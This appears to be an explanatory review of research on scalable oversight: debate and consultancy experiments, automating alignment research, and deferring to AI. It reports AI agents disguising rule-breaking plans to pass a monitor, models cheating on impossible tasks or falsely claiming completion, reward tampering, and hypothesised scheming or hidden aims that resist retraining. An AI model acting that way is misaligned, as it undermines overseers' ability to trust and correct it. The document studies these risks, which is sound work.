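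The ministers would have more trouble with the "AI CEO" model. Suppose one AI advised them to reject the treaty because this would split a rival alliance and lead to new negotiations in three years and a much better treaty in nine. The ministers couldn't test that advice with any of the inputs in the table. They could sensibly set it aside unless the AI could point to benefits they could see much sooner.

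### When the facts also come from AI

If AI systems are far better than people at short-horizon tasks, people will depend on them for facts. Ministers could weigh every consideration perfectly and still choose badly because the chip count they got from AI was wrong. Christiano warned that people might also need AI to contain other AI, and that if misalignment was widespread, the systems defending people could side with the ones they were supposed to contain.

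He compared human judges to people who know nothing about software or logistics but have to oversee the senior engineers building Amazon. In his comparison, the engineers care only about looking good that day and argue with one another about every proposal. He doubted that a layperson could settle such an argument. He thought society gets good results from experts mainly because people build up trust in them over a long time.

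Barak replied that the engineers would have to promise something measurable, such as making the website respond faster by a stated amount. Managers can check the website's speed even if they can't read the code. He expected different AI systems, each with its own objective, to propose changes, write them, test them and evaluate the results.

The same approach could help the ministers if they choose their measurements well. Suppose 60 sites have enough chips, and both AIs leave out the same 20. Visiting sites from their lists would never reveal the omission. But if officials used electricity records to pick ten of the 60 sites at random, they would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing from the lists. This works only if no AI can alter the electricity records.

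Christiano worried more about what happens when developers train AI on such measurements. An AI that is rewarded when the website looks fast and its users look happy can earn that reward by doing good work, or by hiding complaints and tampering with the logs. He thought small cases of tampering were likely and not very serious. In 2022 he roughly guessed that there was a 40 per cent chance of tampering becoming a significant problem soon enough to matter if developers kept using similar methods. Barak suggested keeping training separate from use, so that an AI would have no stake in how any particular piece of its code performed once a company used it.

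### Could short-term training produce long-term aims?

The ministers' position would be worse if the AIs supplying the facts had long-term aims of their own. An AI that wanted fewer limits on computing power would have a reason to exaggerate the cost of inspections. It would only need to be good enough at economics to bias an estimate without anyone noticing, not better than people at strategy.

Barak and Edelman argue that short-term training shouldn't normally create such aims. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that generates long passages but was trained to predict one token at a time in text that people had written. If it had been trying to make its own output as predictable as possible over a whole passage, it could have repeated "blah" endlessly. The first few repetitions would be surprising, but after about ten the next would be almost certain. GPT-3 doesn't do this,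 because its training never rewarded it for giving up accuracy now to make later predictions easier.

They apply the same reasoning to an AI that writes both software and the tests for its future software. If its training rewarded each task separately, the AI never learned to accept a low score for writing a faulty test now so that its later software would pass easily.

Christiano described two ways long-term aims could arise anyway. The first begins with tampering, such as an AI faking user reports. Suppose the company discovers this after six months and trains the AI not to do it again. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid anything the company would discover within six months. Each time the company looks further back for misconduct, it could teach the AI to plan over a longer period.

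The other way requires no such mistake by the company. An AI might develop some long-term aim during training. If it understands that training will change this aim when it performs badly, it has a reason to perform well. Many different long-term aims would therefore produce the same good performance as an honest attempt at the task, so the developer couldn't tell them apart by their results. Christiano estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

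Edelman thought this possible but speculative. An AI with a distant aim has to work out each time that doing the task well will serve that aim. An AI that aims only to do the task can improve directly from one attempt to the next, so he expected training to favour the second kind. He also pointed out that the essay's conclusion would fail only if hidden aims arose very consistently, because otherwise people would still have powerful short-term systems to help them.

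Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if hidden aims were inconsistent, but people might still be unable to tell which systems had them. So even if some of the ministers' advisers are honest, the ministers still need a way to recognise when an honest adviser has exposed a dishonest one.

### Ten inputs that all have to be right

Even honest inputs can let a decision down if it needs every one of them to be right. Suppose that the decision on the treaty depends on ten inputs, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is

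$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

so almost one decision in five would rest on at least one error. With twenty inputs the chance falls to 67 per cent. For ten inputs to be right together 95 per cent of the time, each would need to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time. AI systems far ahead of people on details might reach that level, but people would then find it hard to confirm that they had.

Many decisions would stay the same despite a few errors. If the scheme looks so worthwhile that it would take at least three wrong inputs to reverse the conclusion, independent errors would reverse it less than once in a thousand cases. Some versions of debate require an honest argument to have a similar stability. The ministers can test for this stability by changing each input in turn. If the cost of inspections could double without changing their decision, they can accept a rough estimate of it and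 spend their time on the chip count.

The errors may not be independent, though, especially if one model supplies all the inputs. In the extreme case, all ten inputs are right 98 per cent of the time and all ten are wrong the other 2 per cent. A decision that needs every input to be right then has a 98 per cent chance of resting on sound facts, up from 82 per cent with independent errors. But a decision that can tolerate two errors fails once in fifty cases, instead of less than once in a thousand.

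Average accuracy is less informative when an AI is deliberately deceptive. A dishonest AI could supply nine accurate inputs and falsify the one most likely to change the decision. Its accuracy on the other nine would make the ministers more likely to believe the false one. They would do better to focus most of their checking on the inputs that could reverse the decision, and to get those inputs from more than one source.

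## The case that big-picture questions are the hardest to oversee

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that people are much worse at evaluating work when all they can do is think about it. He is writing about *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, but the reasoning applies to any question that people can't settle by experiment or proof. For example, ministers deciding whether to sign an AI treaty could send officials to count data centres, but had no similar way to check whether signing was wise. If Carlsmith is right, big-picture questions may be the hardest to oversee even if AI is only slightly ahead of people on them.

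### What makes work checkable

Carlsmith divides work into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

What he calls "number go up" work is the easiest to evaluate. When developers train a language model to predict text from the internet, they can measure its errors on text it hasn't seen. They can then check whether a new training method reduces those errors without understanding the method. Much of the research that makes AI more capable has similar measures.

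*Normal science* takes more judgement. A biologist reviewing a paper asks whether the experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits other data and what it predicts. Experts can argue about all of this, but over time they have come to agree on a great deal. Carlsmith attributes this agreement to experiments, which can show that an idea is wrong, and to mathematics and logic, which give strict ways to check an argument. Fields with less access to these tools tend to struggle. Neuroscientists can observe only some of what happens in the brain, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

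In *conceptual research*, people form a view by thinking and arguing, without experiments or proofs to rely on, and they never get to see the answer. Most big-picture questions are of this kind. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. He also includes parts of alignment research, such as choosing an overall strategy or judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that an AI is safe.

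Carlsmith divides research by how people can check a result, whatever kind of thinking produced it. His division therefore allows for a commenter's objection that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. Einstein's theory of relativity changed physicists' basic concepts, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because it made predictions they could test. Whether a question is conceptual also depends on when people need the answer. It may be clear in twenty years whether the treaty worked, but the ministers have to decide now, so for them the question is conceptual.

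### What lasting disagreement shows

Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating conceptual work. His evidence is that disagreements in fields such as philosophy and politics are widespread, persistent and hard to resolve. If people could reliably recognise the right answers, those who had heard the same arguments should gradually come to agree.

Disagreement limits how reliable a group can be, even when nobody knows who is right. If 60 per cent of experts predict that a treaty will hold and 40 per cent predict that it will fail, at most 60 per cent are right. A minister who asks one at random therefore has at most a 60 per cent chance of hearing the correct answer.

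AI safety researchers themselves disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so anyone who wants an AI to match the top human experts has to say who those experts are.

The evidence from disagreement has limits. Two ministers may accept the same forecast but differ over how much risk to take, which doesn't show that either has misjudged the facts. Carlsmith's definition of big-picture questions also makes people's record on them look worse, because a question no longer counts as one once someone finds a way to test it. He accepts that thinking about such questions gives some guidance, and that philosophy, ethics and politics have made progress.

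Agreement can mislead too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, although they had no evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 eventually forced them to give up the idea. Ministers who share a mistaken view of a treaty may never get such clear evidence against it.

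### Why a narrow gap may not help

The argument from short-horizon expertise implies that the capability gap between the AI and the judge will be small on big-picture questions. But the gap can be small because both are bad at the task.

Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether a program has a flaw. Both are far better programmers than the judge, but one of them supplies an input that makes the program crash, and the judge only has to try it. The judge might rule correctly in 95 out of 100 disputes like this. The same two systems then disagree about whether a treaty will hold for twenty years. The judge knows almost as much about treaties as they do but has nothing to test, and might rule correctly in 55 out of 100 such disputes. The judge would then make nine times as many mistakes about treaties as about programs, even though the gap in expertise is much smaller. The judge also won't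 find out which rulings were mistaken, so practice brings little improvement.

A small gap in knowledge gives the judge some protection, because an adviser who knows little more than the judge has fewer ways to mislead. But an AI could know only slightly more than the judge and still be much more persuasive. Readers can rate how convincing a forecast is within minutes, while its accuracy can't be checked for twenty years. A developer who trains AI on readers' ratings could therefore end up with a system that predicts a treaty's effects no better than the ministers do, but is much better at writing forecasts they believe.

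Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to have a similar effect on AI research, leaving the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, suppose an AI writes 100 reports, 20 of which contain a serious mistake, and reviewers catch 15 of the 20. If training removes only the kinds of mistake that reviewers catch, five flawed reports remain, and the reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them. If the subject were harder and reviewers caught only two of the 20, training would leave 18 flawed reports, and the reviewers would again find nothing wrong.

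### Training AI to seek the truth

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, responds to this worry in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He attributes it to Wentworth and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, and summarises it as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People who don't know how to do a piece of research may train an AI to repeat their own mistakes, and may find even grading the research too hard. Clymer recalls that in 2021 people were confused about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about how suddenly AI would become powerful. AI systems could leave people similarly confused by making reasonable points that nobody knows how to judge.

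To address this, Clymer proposes *training for truth-seeking*. Developers give AI systems research questions and score how they reach their conclusions, including how they respond to new evidence and whether they notice the important uncertainties. Graders can do this without knowing the right answer, as long as they can recognise good reasoning.

Graders also need to avoid rewarding systems for agreeing with them, so Clymer would choose questions on which they have no strong opinions. For instance, he would ask how student loan policies affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several systems under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament" of advisers. When the developers had to decide whether to release a new model, the advisers would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give a combined answer.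 Clymer thinks the developers should defer to the advisers if their conclusions are better than those people would otherwise reach.

To find out whether the training works, developers could withhold everything written after 2020 and see whether the advisers forecast later events better than people do, or rediscover the main findings of later research. This would test their judgement on questions that a few years are enough to answer, but it would be weaker evidence of how well they judge a treaty whose effects take decades.

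Clymer acknowledges that the method fails if the systems are seriously misaligned at the start. An AI whose goal is human approval could learn to look like a truth-seeker and stop behaving like one when seeking the truth would not win approval. The systems must also stay aligned as their research gets harder, and he suggests that they could monitor one another for signs of change.

Critics in the comments doubt that developers could tell whether they had succeeded. One argues that any AI trained to look well-behaved will look well-behaved. Another concern is that an AI can tell whether it is doing original research or a task that people know how to grade. Hiding the difference might mean withholding so much knowledge that the AI would be little use as a researcher. Clymer replies that people have messy motives too, yet groups of people often move in sensible directions over time. His critic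 answers that most groups asked to solve alignment would eventually drift into doing something else.

### Trust that has to be earned

In Clymer's plan, people check the AI's reasoning on questions they can follow, then rely on what they know about the system for questions they can't. Carlsmith expects this kind of process-focused evaluation to matter more as people become less able to judge the work itself. This approach departs from the minimal-trust ideal because people end up trusting an AI, although only after it has given them reasons to.

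Carlsmith wants an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, and he proposes building it in stages. Developers would first automate the research that people can test by experiment. They would then use these AIs to run a very large number of experiments on evaluation. The experiments could show which kinds of debate help judges, how an AI's behavior varies between kinds of task, what researchers can learn by looking inside a model, and how to detect *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real aims from the people in charge. People would then use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual research by AI.

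He is cautiously optimistic that people can get this far without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He also expects commercial pressure to help, since companies that want AI to design products or cure cancer need ways to evaluate its work. But he thinks it very possible that research to make AI more capable is easier to automate than alignment research. Capabilities could then outpace alignment while people are still learning how to evaluate alignment research.

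The later steps are also the hardest to test. Debate experiments need questions with known answers so researchers can check whether the judge was right, and philosophy and politics have few such questions. Carlsmith admits that the experiments might show that even the best forms of scalable oversight don't go very far.

Scheming makes this harder, because a scheming AI could sabotage its research or do worse work than it is capable of. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful experimental work from an AI they suspect of scheming, as long as they can check the work rigorously. However, he calls the idea scary and would want it to be temporary. He is less hopeful about getting conceptual research this way. A minimal-trust architecture may therefore be enough for work that people can test, but conceptual work also requires evidence that the AI is trustworthy.

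### AI researchers that fix measurable faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report an experiment relevant to the first step. Working with Anthropic, they had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
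| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
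| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. If a monitoring AI approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's methods.

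Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{fraction}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would get 0.5, because it had closed half the distance to a perfect score. The researchers combined the fractions from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57. A method scored zero overall unless it improved the model on every benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

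The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. In every case, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the bad behaviour in almost all tests where another AI tried to provoke it in conversation.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

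The comparison favored the AI agents, which could see their scores and try again, while the people couldn't. The researchers also compared the best of roughly 150 AI methods with the best of about four human ideas for each failure, and the best of many noisy scores is likely to include some luck. They therefore present the result as evidence that AI can find promising methods on a scale that people can't match, not as a direct comparison of ability.

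In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated test of the ten failures. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents disguised a plan that broke the rules so that the monitor would approve it. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases of cheating, and an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have cheated more without being caught.

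The experiment is good evidence that AI can do "number go up" alignment research. It is weaker evidence about the normal science in Carlsmith's first step, because people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days, since each experiment would take much longer. When the agents worked to improve only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise. If training against one test of sycophancy doesn't reliably improve a model's results on others, developers have little reason to assume that good results on such tests will carry over to advice about a treaty.

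### Handing over the decisions

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers letting AI systems do virtually all the work of managing AI risk. The systems would build and align their successors, deal with outside threats and decide on strategy. People would keep control of longer-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the world. Once people had fully deferred, they could no longer prevent a disaster if the systems were seriously misaligned. Full deference would therefore require much more than minimal trust, although Greenblatt thinks people could defer on some tasks well before others.

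He hopes the first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, only good enough to make their successors wiser and more trustworthy, and that those successors would do the same. He calls the range of good-enough starting points a "Basin of Good Deference", but he is unsure how hard it would be to reach. He would hand over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the work requires, because he expects more capable systems to be harder to align.

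People would decide whether to hand over to AI systems mainly by testing how the systems behave. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming and anything else that would make such tests very misleading. Even so, he expects the testing to be difficult, and probably "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months. The systems would have to make judgements that nobody could check, at a scale too large to rehearse in full. He still guesses that, given a good start, the systems would have more than a 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps a month over outside threats.

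Greenblatt doesn't think disagreement among human experts rules this out. He names four people, including Soares, who disagree a great deal about AI safety, and thinks AI with judgement as good as any of theirs would probably be adequate. Poor judgement might make the work several times slower, but human researchers would have the same problem if they did it themselves. He would also combine different styles of reasoning and test how well each would have predicted past events.

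This answer is more convincing for mistakes that only waste time. Scientists can usually recover from a bad theory because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks this protection because developers who wrongly conclude that an AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

### When good conduct does not carry over

All of these plans rely on good conduct carrying over to tasks that people can't check. Bowkis and colleagues think this could fail even if no AI is scheming. In one of their examples, an AI has to design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. People can't easily grade the design, so they train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over. If those tests don't measure honesty, the AI may learn to predict their results very well without learning how to detect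 a lie, and people won't notice if they can't grade the new experiment.

Current models already behave worse on some harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29 per cent of the time. People can catch these cases because they know the tasks are impossible, an advantage they don't have when they ask for a twenty-year strategy.

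Even if every piece of research is sound, someone still has to combine the results into one judgement about whether an AI is safe, and that is conceptual work. Suppose people start with even odds that a new AI is scheming, and each of ten favourable papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a thousand. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there was a one-in-ten chance from the start that the theory was wrong and the results would look favourable even if the AI was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9 per cent. An assessor who overlooks the shared theory will underestimate that chance by a factor of about ninety.

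Developers could be more confident that good conduct will carry over if they had a reliable theory of when it does, or a better way to grade the difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on substitutes, such as questions that only experts can answer, or finished research that the AI hasn't seen. Failure on these would be a clear warning, but even after an encouraging success, developers would still have to guess whether the AI will do as well on questions that no expert can answer.

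## Whether human judges can decide well between AI systems that know more

The proofs about debate rely on a judge who rules correctly once a dispute is narrowed to a small enough point, but people can make mistakes even then. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for this by stating its guarantees in terms of two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. No proof can supply these rates, so researchers have to measure them, usually by giving people disputes with known answers.

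### Judges who had not read the text

Many early experiments gave the debaters an advantage by hiding a text, such as a long story, from the judge. Both debaters could read the text, and they argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. For comparison, researchers used *consultancy*, in which a single AI or person argues for one answer and the judge can ask them questions. In most experiments, the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

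*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Many of the mistakes people made after a consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

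In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate about a text the judges could not see. Debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In consultancy, by contrast, *Confirmation bias* notes that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weak language models as the judges. When the debaters had no access to text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

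Hiding a text from the judge is an imperfect substitute for giving the debaters greater ability. A judge who hasn't read a detective story can still understand it, so a debater can supply the missing information by quoting the page where the butler hides the key. But someone who knows no string theory may be unable to follow a calculation even when shown all of it. The experiments with hidden texts therefore show that debate can pass on information, but they are much weaker evidence that it can make up for a judge's lack of skill.

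Debaters seem to need some advantage over the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested weaker AI judges on answers from stronger models. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People who oversee AI will often already have views on the questions they judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy.

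Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, arguing both sides. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters had no hidden text, so any advantage had to come from what the model knew and how well it argued.

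| Experiment | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped the judges in both experiments, but consultancy didn't. The judges were still wrong in 30 per cent of cases in one experiment and 42 per cent in the other.

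The larger experiment also gives weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Carro and colleagues divided the participants among five conditions. Of the 92 people who saw debates, 38 answered correctly beforehand and 53 did afterwards. Chance is unlikely to explain that improvement. But with only 92 people, the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47 to 68 per cent, a range that includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This group also started well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

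Carro and colleagues wrote the disputed statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them. They also point out that the questions were hard because the facts were unfamiliar, and that they didn't require long chains of reasoning. How people judge a question about the history of supersonic airliners is therefore a poor guide to how they would judge a twenty-year strategy.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, verdicts that people gave with at least 85 per cent confidence were more reliable than the rest. Of these, 75 per cent were correct, but they made up only 28 per cent of all verdicts. When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with one another before giving a final answer, but the discussion itself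 did not improve accuracy. A company could therefore act on confident majorities and send the other disputes for further checks.

Weaker AI judges gave less consistent results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Many of the models probably knew the answers already, so reading a debate added little and could lead them to abandon a correct answer.

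Debate may not be the best way to help a weak judge either. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak AI judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 comparisons when two AI consultants worked together to resolve their disagreement than when two AIs debated. But if the consultants colluded, the judge would have no opposing AI to expose them.

### What a single persuasive adviser can do

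In the consultancy sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, a single AI often talked judges out of a correct answer. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge's final answer was right in only 49 per cent of these. In 83 other sessions, the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and the judge changed their mind in 75 per cent.

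The truth was more persuasive than falsehood, but false arguments still persuaded about half of the people who had been right. Debate gave some protection, as judges with mainstream beliefs went from right to wrong in 9 per cent of debates, compared with 23 per cent of consultancy sessions.

Evidence that AI can persuade people is a reason to worry about advice from one AI, but it doesn't show whether people can judge between two that disagree. When equally persuasive systems argue opposite sides, the result depends on how much being right helps a side persuade the judge. Rahman and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, as Irving and colleagues had proposed, so their results don't show what happens when the dishonest side argues much better.

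Consultancy also left people with misplaced confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy, so those who had heard a single adviser would have scored better by always saying 50 per cent.

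### A harder standard than a consultant who is often wrong

If a consultant is wrong half the time, someone who believes everything it says will be right only half the time, so debate can easily look good by comparison. But AI systems in ordinary use choose their own answers and are usually right. If a system is right 75 per cent of the time, a person who accepts all its answers will also be right 75 per cent of the time, which is better than the judges did after debates in either of the experiments above.

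*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, applies this harder standard. The researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they would with an advanced model that simply argued for its own answer.

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with an AI assistant outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. A reanalysis cast doubt on whether this showed that people could find the assistant's mistakes by questioning it. On a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people asked the assistant nothing. Those who reset the conversation, which the instructions had recommended as a way to catch mistakes, were also less likely to answer correctly.

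The researchers suggest that many people simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI told them. A made-up example shows how this strategy could beat both the person and the AI without any scrutiny of the AI's arguments. Suppose a person faces 100 questions with two possible answers each, knows 20 of the answers for certain, and would have to guess the rest. Alone, the person gets about 60 right. If the AI is right on 70 per cent of every kind of question, the two together get

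$$20 + 0.7 \times 80 = 76$$

right, compared with 70 for the AI alone. The extra six come entirely from facts the person knew and the AI didn't. If the AI improves to 98 per cent, the strategy gives 98.4 correct answers and the person's contribution almost disappears.

This reanalysis is suggestive but not conclusive. People may ask more questions when a problem is hard, so difficulty could explain both the longer conversations and the wrong answers. The pattern also did not appear in the experiment's other task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. They could not have known those answers beforehand, so the assistant must have helped them in some other way.

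### Two attempts to help people check an AI

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly.

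In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions while talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before using the AI | about 55% |
| People who talked to the AI | 69% |
| People who also saw arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

Talking to the AI helped people a great deal, but on average they would have done better by always accepting its first answer. The arguments for both sides gave no clear benefit overall, though they did help when the AI's own answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

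The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people got the right answer even though the AI had first given the wrong one. In 20 of them, the AI had changed to the right answer itself. In 40, people had caught the AI contradicting itself, combined useful information from several questions, or both. This shows that people can sometimes catch mistakes by questioning an AI, but an AI that was good at lying would avoid contradicting itself.

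The main experiment gave people more time and better information. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer. For example, if GPT-4 had chosen between two Lojban translations because one contained the word for "cry" and the other the word for "scream", the list included an instruction to look up both words.

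The people with the lists got 73 per cent of the questions right and those without got 74 per cent. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without doing any research. Ten other people answered the questions with no AI help and averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people with an AI adviser. A group of ten is too small to show that the AI did harm, but these two scores suggest that skilled people could have found many of the answers themselves.

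Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants often wrote that they had found nothing contradicting the AI, and took this as a sign that it was right. But a wrong legal argument can contain several true statements about the law, so someone who confirms them one by one may become more certain of a false conclusion. Paying some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't remove the effect.

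Experts reviewed the lists of questions for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39 per cent of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Better guidance might have helped. Recchia and colleagues also stress that they tested simple methods and not a full debate, so their results are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general.

Their results do support having people form a view before they learn the AI's answer, as a precaution. This may be difficult in the cases that matter most. Someone deciding whether a new AI is safe will usually know that it claims to be safe, and may already think highly of its abilities.

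### Combining judgements made separately

People could still improve on a more accurate AI if they were right on the questions it got wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, checked for this using 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, covering factual knowledge, scientific reasoning, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people answered the questions without AI help, and GPT-5-mini answered them too. The researchers then used the AI's answer when the AI was confident and the human answer when it was not.

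The combination was right on 69.3 per cent of the questions used for the comparison, and the AI alone on 68.9 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between the two answers would have reached about 78 per cent. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions people had right and the AI had wrong, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong.

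Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with 191 questions on which the AI was unusually unsure by showing them its two most likely answers with a short explanation of both. This raised human accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the AI's 37.7 per cent. But most of the gain came when the AI's preferred answer was correct, so people had mainly learned to agree with it. When that answer was wrong, they improved by only about five percentage points, which could have been chance.

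Splitting questions into smaller ones helped with some tasks, including questions about long stories, but people who used it to detect deception got none of the questions right. The researchers think the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but left out whether someone in it was deceiving the others. This is worrying for a minimal-trust architecture that relies on breaking disputes down, because the evidence of a lie may be in how the parts fit together.

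In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from keeping judgements separate. In their method, a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them. The researchers applied this rule to more than 41,000 existing human decisions about matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

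The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own view adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas a second person who hadn't seen the advice reached the AI's answer in 71 per cent of such disputes. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted them usually kept their own correct answer, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. That loss may matter more than the average gain to someone worried about rare but serious failures by an otherwise reliable AI.

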